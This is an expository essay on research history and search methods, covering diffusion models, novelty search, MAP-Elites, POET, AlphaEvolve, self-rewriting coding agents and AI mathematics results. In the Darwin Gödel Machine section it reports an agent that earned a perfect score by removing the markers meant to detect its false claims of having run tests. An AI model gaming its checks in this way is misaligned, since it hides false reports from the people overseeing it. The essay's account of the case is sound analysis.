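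This division seems about right. Nvidia opened its graphics chips to general programming in 2007, researchers released ImageNet in 2009, and dropout appeared in 2012. On the strict test, AlexNet came almost as soon as its ingredients were available. On the generous test, a larger field might have found dropout, or a substitute, by 2009 or 2010 and saved two or three years.

Hardware also depends on demand. Rosenblatt's team built a special machine for the perceptron, and if neural networks had been popular in the 1980s, companies might have designed chips for them long before video games created a market for powerful graphics cards. Such chips could have brought the date forward by a few more years, but they probably wouldn't have made up for a factor of three million in speed, and they wouldn't have supplied the photographs.

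The two delays therefore can't be added together. If backpropagation had caught on in 1970, researchers would have had sixteen more years to work on small networks and would surely have learned something useful, but they would still have had to wait for the chips and the web.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Diffusion models are a more recent case, so computers and data had less time to change. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) lists video, proteins, new materials and weather forecasting among the models' many current uses.

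Training starts with a real picture, which the computer gradually ruins. At each step it shrinks every pixel value very slightly and adds a little random noise. After 1,000 steps the result is practically indistinguishable from static. There is a shortcut to any step *t*, so the computer needn't go through them all:

noisy picture = √*a*ₜ × original + √(1 − *a*ₜ) × noise

The number *a*ₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as *t* grows. In the version that made diffusion models popular, the original's share, √*a*ₜ, is about 0.28 halfway through and below 0.01 at the end.

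The computer picks a random picture and a random step, mixes in the noise and uses the network to predict the noise that was added. It then adjusts the network's weights to make the prediction more accurate. After many thousands of rounds, the network can estimate the noise in almost any picture. To make a new picture, the computer starts from pure static, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes a little of it and repeats this 1,000 times. Because the network was trained on noisy versions of real pictures, the static slowly turns into something that resembles a real picture.

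### From a physics analogy to image generators

Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, took the idea for diffusion models from the physics of how substances spread, such as ink in water. Most of the mathematics was older, and Wojtowytsch (2026), in *Diffusion models*, dates the theoretical foundations to the 1980s.

The 2015 diffusion model did respectably on simple tests. On a handwritten-digit test where a perfect model would score about 349, it scored 317 and a generative adversarial network (GAN) scored 325. GANs, which train one network to make pictures and another to tell them from real ones, were the exciting new method at the time. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* (2023), diffusion models produced worse-looking images than GANs and were much too slow. Sohl-Dickstein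 told the magazine that he didn't think people found the work exciting.

Four years later, *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (Song and Ermon, 2019) described a very similar method. Song and Ermon trained a network to estimate, at many levels of noise, which small changes would make a noisy picture more probable. To generate a picture, they applied those changes while gradually lowering the noise. Yang Song told Quanta Magazine that he hadn't known about diffusion models. Sohl-Dickstein emailed him after publication to point out the connection.

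Ho, Jain and Abbeel joined the two lines of work in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). They tested several versions of the training method with the same kind of network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. They measured quality by FID, which compares generated pictures with real ones; lower is better.

| What the network predicts | How training scores a prediction | FID |
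|---|---|---|
| A slightly cleaner picture, with a learned amount of randomness | Original formula | 23.69 |
| A slightly cleaner picture, with a fixed amount of randomness | Original formula | 13.22 |
| A slightly cleaner picture | Simplified formula | Training unstable |
| The added noise, with a fixed amount of randomness | Original formula | 13.51 |
| The added noise | Simplified formula | 3.17 |

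The top row is the closest to the 2015 method, and its score is near the 25.32 that Song and Ermon had reported. The simplified formula gives less weight to nearly clean pictures, so training concentrates on the harder ones. Neither of the last two changes worked alone, but together they cut the FID by about three quarters. Predicting the noise made little difference under the original formula, and the simplified formula failed when the network predicted a cleaner picture. A researcher who tried one change at a time would probably have given up on both.

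The best GAN in the comparison that also worked without labels scored 3.26, so the new method was only just ahead. GANs were still better on larger pictures. StyleGAN, for example, scored 2.65 on pictures of bedrooms, against 4.90 for the best diffusion model. Even so, the diffusion models' pictures were good enough to attract attention, and within about two years commercial image generators such as DALL·E 2 used diffusion.

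### Could someone have done it in 2015?

The data existed. CIFAR-10 dates from 2009, and Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had used it themselves.

Hardware probably wasn't the obstacle either, at least for small pictures. Ho and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model in 10.6 hours on Google hardware that they compare to eight V100 graphics chips. A V100 does about 16 trillion ordinary operations a second, or up to 125 trillion of a less precise kind that suits neural networks. One of the best cards of 2015, Nvidia's Titan X, did between 6 and 7 trillion. Eight of them would have needed about a day or a little over eight days, depending on whether the V100's lower or higher speed is the right comparison. A well-equipped university group could have managed that, though each failed experiment would have taken days instead of hours.

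Larger pictures would have been much harder. At the training speed that Ho and colleagues report, their standard bedroom model took nearly 13 days to train. On eight graphics cards from 2015, it would have taken between one and eight months. Someone could probably have shown in 2015 that diffusion models worked well on small pictures, but the striking results on large ones would have been slow and expensive to produce.

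The supporting ideas are harder to judge. A method for training networks by denoising, which both later papers drew on, dates from 2011. The 2020 network's overall layout, called a U-Net, appeared in 2015, shortly after the first version of the diffusion paper. Other parts came later. Wide residual networks, the basis for its building blocks, appeared in 2016. Ho and colleagues also adapted the design of PixelCNN++, an image model from 2017, and used the transformer's way of marking positions, from the same year, to represent how noisy a picture was. Group normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady size, came in 2018, but they chose it only to simplify their code.

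A diffusion model doesn't need all of these parts. The 2015 model, for example, had its own way of telling the network which step it was on. But the table above compares training methods in a modern network, so it doesn't show how well the best method would have worked in a network from 2015. The breakthrough was possible in 2015 or 2016 if the choice of network mattered little, but not until 2017 if it required something like PixelCNN++.

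Few people were trying, so the second half of the test is easily met. Two researchers wrote the 2019 paper and three wrote the 2020 one, which appeared less than a year later. The breakthrough also didn't require a long series of discoveries. Ho and colleagues needed both earlier lines of work, but Song and Ermon hadn't relied on the 2015 paper, so the chain was shorter than the dates suggest. (The number of steps that must happen one after another is called serial depth.)

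Researchers could also reach diffusion models by more than one route. *Tracing the Principles Behind Modern Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that diffusion models, Song and Ermon's method, and the later flow matching method use the same recipe but train the network to predict different things. An idea that researchers can reach from several directions is easier for a large search to find, and anyone who read both literatures could have seen the connection between the first two methods.

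### The neglected ideas that nobody celebrates

People tell the stories of neural networks and diffusion models because both ideas eventually succeeded. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from successes alone because the failures have been forgotten. Suppose a field neglects 1,000 ideas and three of them later succeed, a success rate of 0.3 per cent. A historian who studies only those three will find years of neglect behind each one and may conclude that neglected ideas are likely to succeed.

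Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues mention more than fifteen other ways of modelling data, including minimum probability flow, generative stochastic networks and reweighted wake-sleep. A few, such as GANs, became very influential, but most never did. Someone choosing an underrated method in 2015 would have seen all of them without knowing which one would soon make the best pictures.

A large workforce wouldn't have had to choose between methods. If a company had put ten researchers on each of twenty methods, including diffusion, it would have had more people working on diffusion than the 2019 and 2020 papers had authors combined. This is the best argument in these histories for a mass search, but it depends on somebody having already published the idea. It therefore supports searching through neglected papers much better than searching for ideas that nobody has had.

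Cyc is a counterexample. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 to give computers common sense by writing down everyday knowledge as logical rules. In 1986 he estimated that it would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. His team kept going for decades after most AI researchers had turned to systems that learn from data. It put in well over 1,000 person-years of work and added more than 20 million rules and facts. Cyc found some commercial and government users, but it never produced the general common sense that Lenat wanted. Language models later acquired much of that ability from text.

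If Cyc had worked, it would be another famous story about a stubborn pioneer whom the field ignored. Its failure shows that persistence and a large budget aren't enough when the direction is wrong. But we can't infer from one failure how often neglected directions fail, or that every version of the idea was hopeless. Cyc was also a single long project, whereas a thousand people could have tried a thousand different designs.

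### How many years more researchers might have saved

Neglect delayed backpropagation by perhaps ten to sixteen years, since the mathematics was already in print and computers were fast enough. The practical benefit of having it sooner would have been much smaller. More researchers might have brought something like AlexNet forward by two or three years, or by five if they had also collected the photographs sooner. They might also have saved no time, because dropout was new in 2012 and it's unclear how well AlexNet would have done with alternatives to it.

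For diffusion models, the most plausible saving seems to be two to four years. It could be as high as five if a 2015 network would have been good enough, or close to zero if the method depended on several later improvements. Researchers could resolve most of this uncertainty with a fairly inexpensive experiment, by training the 2020 method in a network that uses only techniques from 2015 and seeing how good the pictures are.

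## Search methods that reward difference instead of progress

A researcher who changed one thing at a time and kept only what helped would have missed the breakthrough in diffusion models, which needed two changes at once. Such a problem is deceptive, meaning that a search that always follows the score is likely to miss the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare it to a Chinese finger trap, where pulling doesn't free your fingers and you first have to push them further in. They argue that the more ambitious a goal is, the harder it is to write a score that doesn't mislead.

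If they are right, a million automated researchers all pursuing the best available score could get stuck in the same place. It might work better to reward them for trying something different, even when the results are poor. Computer scientists have tried this on much smaller problems.

### A robot in a maze

Lehman and Stanley's main test problem is a simulated robot in a two-dimensional maze. Six sensors measure the distance to the nearest obstacle in different directions, and four more show roughly where the goal is. A small neural network turns these readings into movements. To find a network that can steer the robot to the goal, they use an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of candidates and copies the ones that do best. The algorithm starts with very simple networks and gradually adds connections.

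The obvious way to score a robot is by how close to the goal it stops. But the hard version of the maze has dead ends that lead towards the goal. Robots that stop in these dead ends score well, so the algorithm keeps copying them. The real route passes through places with much worse scores, so the algorithm rarely copies robots that start along it.

Novelty search ignores the score and works like this:

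1. Run each robot and record its behaviour, which here means only the place where it stops.
2. Find the *k* nearest places where other robots stopped, counting both the current population and an archive of earlier robots. The average distance to them is the robot's novelty.
3. If the novelty is above a threshold, add the robot to the archive.
4. Copy the robots with the highest novelty, change the copies slightly and start again.

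As a formula, the novelty of robot *x* is

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ₁) + dist(*x*, μ₂) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)]

where μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours. In the maze, dist is the square of the distance between two stopping places. Suppose *k* is 3. A robot stops in a crowded dead end beside the goal, and its neighbours are 1, 2 and 3 units away. Its novelty is (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. Another robot stops in an empty corner far from the goal, with neighbours 10, 20 and 30 units away, and has a novelty of about 467. The algorithm copies the second one. Once several robots have reached that corner, stopping there earns little, and later robots have to go somewhere else. Eventually one of the new places is the goal. The program checks whether each robot has arrived, but only so that it knows when to stop.

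The table shows how many runs found a robot that could reach the goal.

| What the algorithm rewards | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze without two outer walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping close to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not tested |

In the hard maze, following the score was no better than choosing at random. Novelty search almost always succeeded, after testing about 35,000 robots on average. Lehman and Stanley also report that novelty search found better ways to make a simulated two-legged robot walk than score-driven search did.

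Running more copies of the score-driven search would probably also have solved the hard maze. If each run succeeds with a chance of 3 in 40, thirty independent runs have about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. But each run could test up to 250,000 robots, so thirty could need 7.5 million tests, more than 200 times as many as novelty search needed on average. Many attempts can make up for a misleading score, but only if each one takes very little compute.

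### Keeping the best of each kind

Unlike novelty search, quality-diversity search tries to improve what it finds. It keeps the best example of each kind of solution instead of one overall best. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes a simple version called MAP-Elites. The user chooses a score and a few features, and the features divide the possible solutions into a grid of cells. The algorithm creates some random solutions and puts each in its cell. It then picks an occupied cell at random, makes a changed copy of the solution there, and works out which cell the copy belongs in. The algorithm keeps the copy if that cell is empty or if the copy scores higher than the solution already there.

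Suppose the solutions are robot bodies, the score is speed, and the features are height and weight. With two levels of each, the grid has four cells. At the start, the short light robot has a speed of 2, the tall light one 5 and the tall heavy one 1, while the short heavy cell is empty. The next four steps might be these:

| Step | Parent | Changed copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tall light, speed 5 | Tall heavy, speed 3 | Replaces the tall heavy robot with speed 1 |
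| 2 | Tall heavy, speed 3 | Short heavy, speed 0.5 | Stays, because the cell was empty |
| 3 | Short heavy, speed 0.5 | Short light, speed 4 | Replaces the short light robot with speed 2 |
| 4 | Short light, speed 4 | Tall light, speed 6 | Replaces the tall light robot with speed 5 |

The new fastest robot is descended from the slowest one in the table. A search that kept only the fastest robot would have thrown away the copy in step 1 and never reached step 4 by this route.

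Mouret and Clune saw something similar when they evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel "retina". They traced the ancestors of four of the final networks and found that each lineage had moved across large parts of the grid. The best network MAP-Elites found also outperformed the best one from an algorithm that selected only for performance.

Their results with simulated soft-bodied robots were less clear. MAP-Elites found a far wider range of working bodies than two other evolutionary algorithms, but its fastest robot was not significantly faster. It was also worse at perfecting the kinds of body it found, probably because it spread its attempts over so many cells. These data were preliminary, with only five to eight finished runs of each algorithm. Still, a search for a new paradigm needs one excellent solution much more than hundreds of decent ones, and only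 one of these two tests showed a clear advantage for MAP-Elites in finding an excellent solution.

A varied collection is most useful when circumstances change. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used this kind of search to prepare a six-legged robot for injuries. Their grid classified ways of walking by the share of time each leg spent on the ground, with five levels per leg. This gave 5⁶, or 15,625, cells, and the algorithm filled about 13,000 of them after simulating millions of ways of walking.

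The researchers then damaged the real robot in four ways, for example by removing one or two of its legs. Its standard hand-designed gait slowed from 0.24 metres a second to 0.05 or less. The robot tried promising gaits from its collection and revised its estimates for similar ones after each trial. It typically needed eight trials and about a minute to find a gait that worked. These gaits typically reached speeds between 0.17 and 0.24 metres a second.

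This division of labour seems the most useful part for AI research. Simulations supplied the variety, and the robot itself had to perform only a handful of tests. Automated researchers could likewise use small experiments to find a variety of methods, then choose a few for large trials. That would work only if the small experiments helped predict the results of the large ones, as the simulations evidently did for the robot.

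### Inventing the problems as well

A maze stays the same however varied the robots become. In nature, new species create problems and opportunities for others. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, describe an algorithm that makes up its own problems. It starts with a simulated two-legged robot on flat ground and repeats three steps:

1. Change some of the existing obstacle courses at random to make new ones.
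2. Train each robot on its own course.
3. Try robots on one another's courses, and replace any robot that a newcomer beats.

The algorithm considers a new course only if a robot scores between 50 and 300 on it, which rules out courses that are too hard or too easy. A score of 230 counts as solving the course. Among the courses that qualify, the algorithm prefers the most unusual.

Exchanging robots between courses was essential. In one run, the robot on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. A copy of it then trained on a course with stumps, and over several hundred rounds it learned to stand up and jump. When POET moved this robot back to the flat course, it developed a faster upright walk and scored 349, against 309 for the crouching robot with the same amount of training. When Wang and colleagues switched off these exchanges, POET solved no courses in the hardest category.

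The researchers also trained new robots directly on some of the courses that POET had solved. The best scores in five attempts were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rough ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps. The robots had learned to stop before an obstacle because they lost 100 points if they fell. Training on a series of gradually harder courses leading up to the target worked fairly well for the easier targets but not for the others.

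These comparisons favour POET, because the researchers took the test courses from those it had already generated and solved. They didn't choose a course in advance and test whether POET could reach it, and Wang and colleagues accept that it can't guarantee reaching a particular target. A company that wants better AI does have a target, even if a vague one. The amount of computation is also a concern, since each of the main runs took about ten days on 256 processor cores just to teach stick-like robots to cross obstacles in two dimensions.

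Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposes using the same approach to produce general AI. An AI-generating algorithm would automate three tasks that researchers now do largely by hand: designing networks, designing their learning methods, and choosing the problems the networks learn from. Adopting this method would itself be a change of paradigm. Clune contrasts it with the usual approach, in which people invent the parts of an intelligent machine separately and must later combine them.

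Clune has two main arguments. First, in computer vision and elsewhere, learned systems replaced hand-designed ones once there was enough data and computing power, and the same could happen to the design of AI itself. Second, evolution, a simple process with no plan, produced human intelligence. This shows that such a process can work, but not that anyone has enough computing power to run it. Clune says that evolution took "unfathomable amounts of computation". He expects shortcuts to reduce this greatly, but leaves open whether enough computing power will arrive in time. He thought, with much uncertainty, that his approach was more likely than the usual one to reach general AI first. He also expected the usual approach to produce better systems in the near to middle term, and so far it has.

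Clune doesn't think an AI-generating algorithm could simply reward intelligence. He borrows an example from Stanley and Lehman, in which breeding bacteria for high IQ test scores would not produce intelligence because all the bacteria would fail the test completely. He says it is a wide open question what to reward instead. His most promising suggestion is to keep a new problem if AI systems trained on earlier problems learn it faster than systems without that training, but still have something to learn.

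He also argues from the history of technology that rewarding engineers for heating food faster would not have produced the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar. But this story has the same weakness as the stories of neglected ideas that later succeeded. Most of what people learned while working on radar never improved cooking, and an engineer in the 1930s who wanted to heat food would have had no reason to start with radar.

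### Who decides what counts as different

All of these methods need someone to define what counts as different. In the maze, Lehman and Stanley recorded only where the robot stopped, which helped because the goal is itself a place. Comparing the robots' neural networks instead would have been much less useful. As Clune points out, a nearly infinite number of networks make a walking robot fall over immediately, and a search could keep finding new ones forever.

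The description doesn't have to be precise. Lehman and Stanley divided the hard maze into squares and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. This made little difference until they used only 16 squares, when the search took about three times as long. Recording 200 points along each robot's path, instead of only the last, did no significant harm either. But when they described each robot by its distance from the goal, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. A robot in a dead end and another on the right route can be equally far from the goal, and this description treats them as identical.

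The walking robot gives some reason for optimism. Cully and colleagues got similar results when they picked six features at random from a list of 63. But people had drawn up that list for a robot that had to walk, and nobody has a comparable list for unknown kinds of AI.

Novelty search also relies on the environment to rule out useless novelty. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, robots could always reach somewhere new by wandering through the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 runs out of 100. Rewarding closeness to the goal did no better, so this failure is not a reason to return to that method.

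Novelty search succeeds less often in harder mazes, even with the walls in place. In the tests in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), it succeeded 48 times in the hard maze, 39 times in a harder one and 24 times in the hardest, each time with the best setting the researchers found. *BR-NS* (2021) describes how a search with many dimensions of behaviour can keep returning to the same places if its archive is too small to keep them on record. An archive of 250 robots was enough for Lehman and Stanley's maze, where a place takes only two numbers to describe. A record of everything that AI researchers have tried would need to be much larger, and its entries would be much harder to compare.

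MAP-Elites also can't add new kinds of cell, as Mouret and Clune acknowledge. If someone in 2010 had set up a grid of computer vision systems, with the type of edge detector on one axis and the way the system combined edges into shapes on the other, a MAP-Elites search could have found the best system for every combination. But AlexNet, which learned its own visual features, would have had no obvious place in the grid. A paradigm jump is likely to cause this problem, because it changes which features of a system are worth comparing.

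### Asking a language model what is interesting

Since nobody has found a good formula for interesting differences, some researchers now use a language model to judge which differences are interesting. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) argues that hand-written measures of novelty invite trivial solutions. A household robot rewarded for learning new tasks might keep rearranging the silverware in slightly different ways. People write a great deal about what interests and bores them, so a model trained on their writing should be able to reproduce some of their judgements.

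One of their tests uses Crafter, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft. They mixed 15 useful tasks, such as collecting wood, with 90 boring variations, such as collecting two pieces or three, and 1,023 extremely difficult tasks. Only about 1 task in 75 was worth practising. Their method first favours tasks on which the AI player's success rate is changing, a sign that the player is learning something. GPT-3 then labels tasks as interesting or boring, given what the player can already do, and the program cuts the chance of practising a boring one by a factor of 1,000. Players trained this way did better than players whose tasks were chosen at random or by learning progress alone. The method also beat both alternatives in two other simulated worlds.

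This improves on a formula, but the test was easy. The researchers had made the boring tasks by changing a number in the useful ones, so GPT-3 mainly had to detect repetition. Deciding whether an unfamiliar way to train neural networks deserves a month's work is much harder.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) describes a successor that doesn't need a list of tasks. A language model invents a task and writes the code for it. The system then finds the most similar tasks in its archive and uses a model to judge whether the new one is interesting compared with them, much as a researcher checks a new idea against the literature. This separate check is useful because a model can't consider the whole archive while inventing a task, and because judging an idea is often easier for a model than producing one.

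A judge like this could save automated researchers from testing thousands of trivial variations on old ideas. It may be less useful for the neglected ideas that a mass search is meant to find, because its standard for what is interesting comes from people. Few researchers found diffusion models exciting in 2015, and a model trained on what researchers were writing then would probably have rated them low too.

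### From mazes to AI research

Novelty search needed about 35,000 attempts to solve the hard maze. That is a small number when each attempt only moves a dot around a simulated maze. If each attempt meant training a model for $10,000, the same number would cost $350 million, and there is no reason to think that a new paradigm could be found in so few attempts.

It is also unclear what to record about each attempt, since a method for training AI has no equivalent of a stopping place in the maze. Researchers could compare written descriptions, but these can make similar methods look different and different methods look similar. For example, diffusion models and Song and Ermon's method were described so differently that it was hard to see how similar they were. Comparing what the trained models can do would be closer to comparing behaviour in the maze, but most new methods would look alike at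 first because their models could do hardly anything.

Some parts of these methods should still carry over. One is to judge new approaches against others of their own kind, as MAP-Elites does. A company that did this in 2015 would have had a reason to keep improving diffusion models even though GANs made better pictures. The hard part is deciding how many approaches to fund and for how long, since each one uses money that could go to the leading approach.

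An owner might also benefit from a minimum score like POET's, which would require every new training method to learn at least one small task before anyone compared it with the rest. This would limit the search, as the outer walls did in the maze, by ruling out the endless supply of methods that are new only because they don't work. The minimum would have to be low, or it would exclude methods that need large networks or unusual data before they learn anything.

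The exchange of robots between courses may be the easiest part to copy. A group that routinely tried each field's techniques on the others' problems might have brought backpropagation from control engineering to neural networks sooner. Automated researchers could do this tirelessly, but the number of pairings grows quickly, since 1,000 techniques and 1,000 problems make a million.

Some AI systems already use parts of this approach. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving computer programs, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, keep archives of varied earlier versions to build on. But both work on problems where a computer can score each attempt.

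## What large-scale AI search has found where results are cheap to check

Trying an idea that will probably fail costs money, and so does checking whether it worked. Suppose each attempt costs $300 and one in a thousand succeeds. If a computer can check each result for almost nothing, each success costs about $300,000. If an expert has to spend a week on each result, at $3,000 a week, each success costs $3.3 million, and experts sometimes make mistakes.

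Many results in programming and mathematics can be checked quickly. A computer can time a program, measure a geometric arrangement, or go through a proof line by line if someone writes the proof in a suitable language. A mass search should do best under these conditions. If AI systems find nothing surprising in these fields, they will probably struggle in AI research, where a fair test of an idea can take weeks of training.

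### AlphaEvolve's loop

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a second program that turns any result into a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. Pick some earlier programs from a store.
2. Show them to a language model, along with their scores, and ask it to change the code.
3. Run the new program and score the result.
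4. Keep it in the store if it is good or different enough, much as quality-diversity search does.

One of AlphaEvolve's test problems asks how many balls can touch a central ball of the same size in 11-dimensional space without overlapping. Given a list of the balls' centres, the evaluator can calculate from the distances between them whether any two overlap. The record was 592, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593. It often does better by evolving a program that searches for arrangements than by writing an arrangement directly. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to a large set of problems, it often writes different search methods for different phases of the work.

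DeepMind's first report covered more than 50 open problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75 per cent of them, beat it on about 20 per cent and fell short on the rest. The later paper covers 67 problems, again with many matches and several improvements. The most widely known improvement was a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice.

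The success rate depends on the choice of problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes AlphaEvolve as a tool mainly for constructing objects with good numerical properties, not as a general problem-solver. In every case someone had already decided what to measure, so AlphaEvolve could break a record but could not propose a different kind of record. Some of the matches may also be partly due to published solutions in the language model's training data.

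### A coding agent that rewrites itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies a similar loop to the agent that does the searching. It starts with one coding agent, a language model plus a program that gives the model tools and instructions. At each step the system picks an agent from its archive, and that agent edits its own program to make a new agent. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and archives it if it can still edit code. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) contrasts this with the older idea of a Gödel machine, an AI that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement, which is much harder than testing it.

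The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The gains came from changes such as better tools for viewing and editing files, and from generating several solutions and choosing among them. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest agent, scores improved much less, as the robot experiments would suggest.

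However, the language model's weights stayed the same throughout, and so did the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. *Darwin Godel Machine* leaves changing those rules to future work. The agents improved the tools around a model, which is useful but far from inventing a new kind of model.

Automatic checks can also fail. In one experiment, researchers wanted agents to stop claiming that they had run tests when they hadn't, and used special markers in the agents' output to detect false claims. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers. With millions of attempts, even a rare trick like this is likely to turn up.

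Later systems have changed how the search chooses parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how productive its whole line of descendants is. This could keep the search from passing over an agent that scores poorly itself but leads to better ones.

### Experiments on a small language model

Andrej Karpathy built a loop of this kind for machine learning in March 2026. His program, autoresearch, gives an AI agent the code that trains a small language model. The agent changes the code, trains the model for five minutes and measures how well the model predicts text it wasn't trained on. The agent keeps the change if the result is better, undoes it if not, and then tries another.

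Karpathy reported that an agent he left running for about two days tried roughly 700 changes. About 20 of them helped, and he found that they also worked on a model with twice as many layers. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11 per cent. For example, the agent found that Karpathy had left out a scaling factor in the part of the network that determines which earlier words matter. It also found better settings for the rule that adjusts the weights.

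It is impressive that an agent could improve code that an expert had already tuned by hand. The improvements are also almost exactly what one would expect from a five-minute test. A method that overtakes the transformer only after a week of training would fail the test every time. The agent also keeps a change only if it helps immediately, so it would probably miss an improvement like diffusion models, which needed two changes at once.

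### Sixty-eight open problems on a fixed budget

An evaluator like AlphaEvolve's needs an object to measure, but most open problems in mathematics require a proof of a general statement. Proofs can be checked by computer too if they are written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A person states the conjecture in Lean, the AI writes a proof or a disproof, and a small trusted program checks every step.

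Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, used Lean to measure how often AI systems can solve important open problems. They quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about earlier evidence: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Bloom runs a website that collects the many hundreds of problems Paul Erdős posed. From the 652 still open in August 2026, he chose 68 that seemed especially difficult and interesting. A person who solved any of them could expect to publish the result in a leading journal.

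Five AI models each got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then ran Astra again, less systematically and with larger budgets, and it solved three more.

| Problem | Informal version | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of some whole numbers have different sums, how large must the largest number be? | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
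| 74 | Can a network need infinitely many colours if two colours almost suffice for every finite part? | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | How many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set? | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Does a network with enough links contain every tree of a given size? | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Is every fraction from 1 up to 2 the growth rate for networks that avoid some pattern? | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

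Astra's chance of success evidently varied a great deal between problems. It solved two problems every time, but on 56 others it made 172 completed attempts without success. If those attempts had even a 2 per cent chance of success on average, the chance of all 172 failing would be only about 3 per cent. More attempts helped with the few problems it solved only some of the time. A thousand more copies would be wasted on problem 74, and nobody knows how many it would take to solve the problems that remain unsolved.

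The official run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 for five solutions, or over $44,000 each. Even that understates how hard it was to find more, because Astra had already solved problem 1 in the official run, but the solution went over the $300 limit and didn't count. On the other hand, some of the extra money went on solving the same problems again, though the six disproofs of problem 74 seem to contain three different arguments.

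A stronger model may have made more difference than repeated attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of the new solutions came from the unreleased model that OpenAI used for its mass release that month. OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it used on each problem, so the two approaches can't be compared at equal compute.

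Without Lean, people would have had to check all this themselves. The First Proof project, which asks for ordinary written proofs, used a pool of thirty expert referees to review 39 AI submissions. But writing proofs in Lean adds work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page AI proof about distances between points that took 1.2 million lines to write in Lean. Most of those lines derive a known result that the 18-page version could cite. Astra may therefore have failed in some cases because it couldn't express a good idea in Lean.

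### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model, and the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. OpenAI therefore posed about eleven problems for each family it published, and if the failures took as long as the successes, each family took only about 30 hours of computing.

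These figures come from OpenAI, and outsiders can't reproduce them. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland replied that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

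About 42 per cent of the main results come with a Lean proof. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) surveyed 38 of the most prominent families and graded the novelty of their central ideas. The table gives six examples, with the status of the Lean proofs as of 11 October. Xie took the status from the manuscripts and their files without running the proofs through Lean.

| Claim | Lean proof of the main result | Xie's grade for the central idea |
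|---|---|---|
| The Unique Games Conjecture, about how well computers can approximate hard problems | Yes | New |
| Fractions approximate π no better than they do a typical number | Yes | New combination, bordering on new |
| No algorithm can decide whether every equation of a certain kind has a solution in fractions | No | New |
| The Hodge conjecture for one class of geometrical objects | No | New combination |
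| Four-dimensional Kakeya sets, which contain a needle pointing in every direction, have full dimension | No | New |
| The zeta function has no zeros in part of the region that the Riemann hypothesis covers | Partly inspected | New combination, leaning towards new |

A Lean proof is strong evidence that the formal statement is true, but readers still have to check that this statement matches the manuscript's claim. For example, OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, included a Lean proof and a written one. Anders Hansen and his colleagues at the University of Cambridge found that the two don't correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs.

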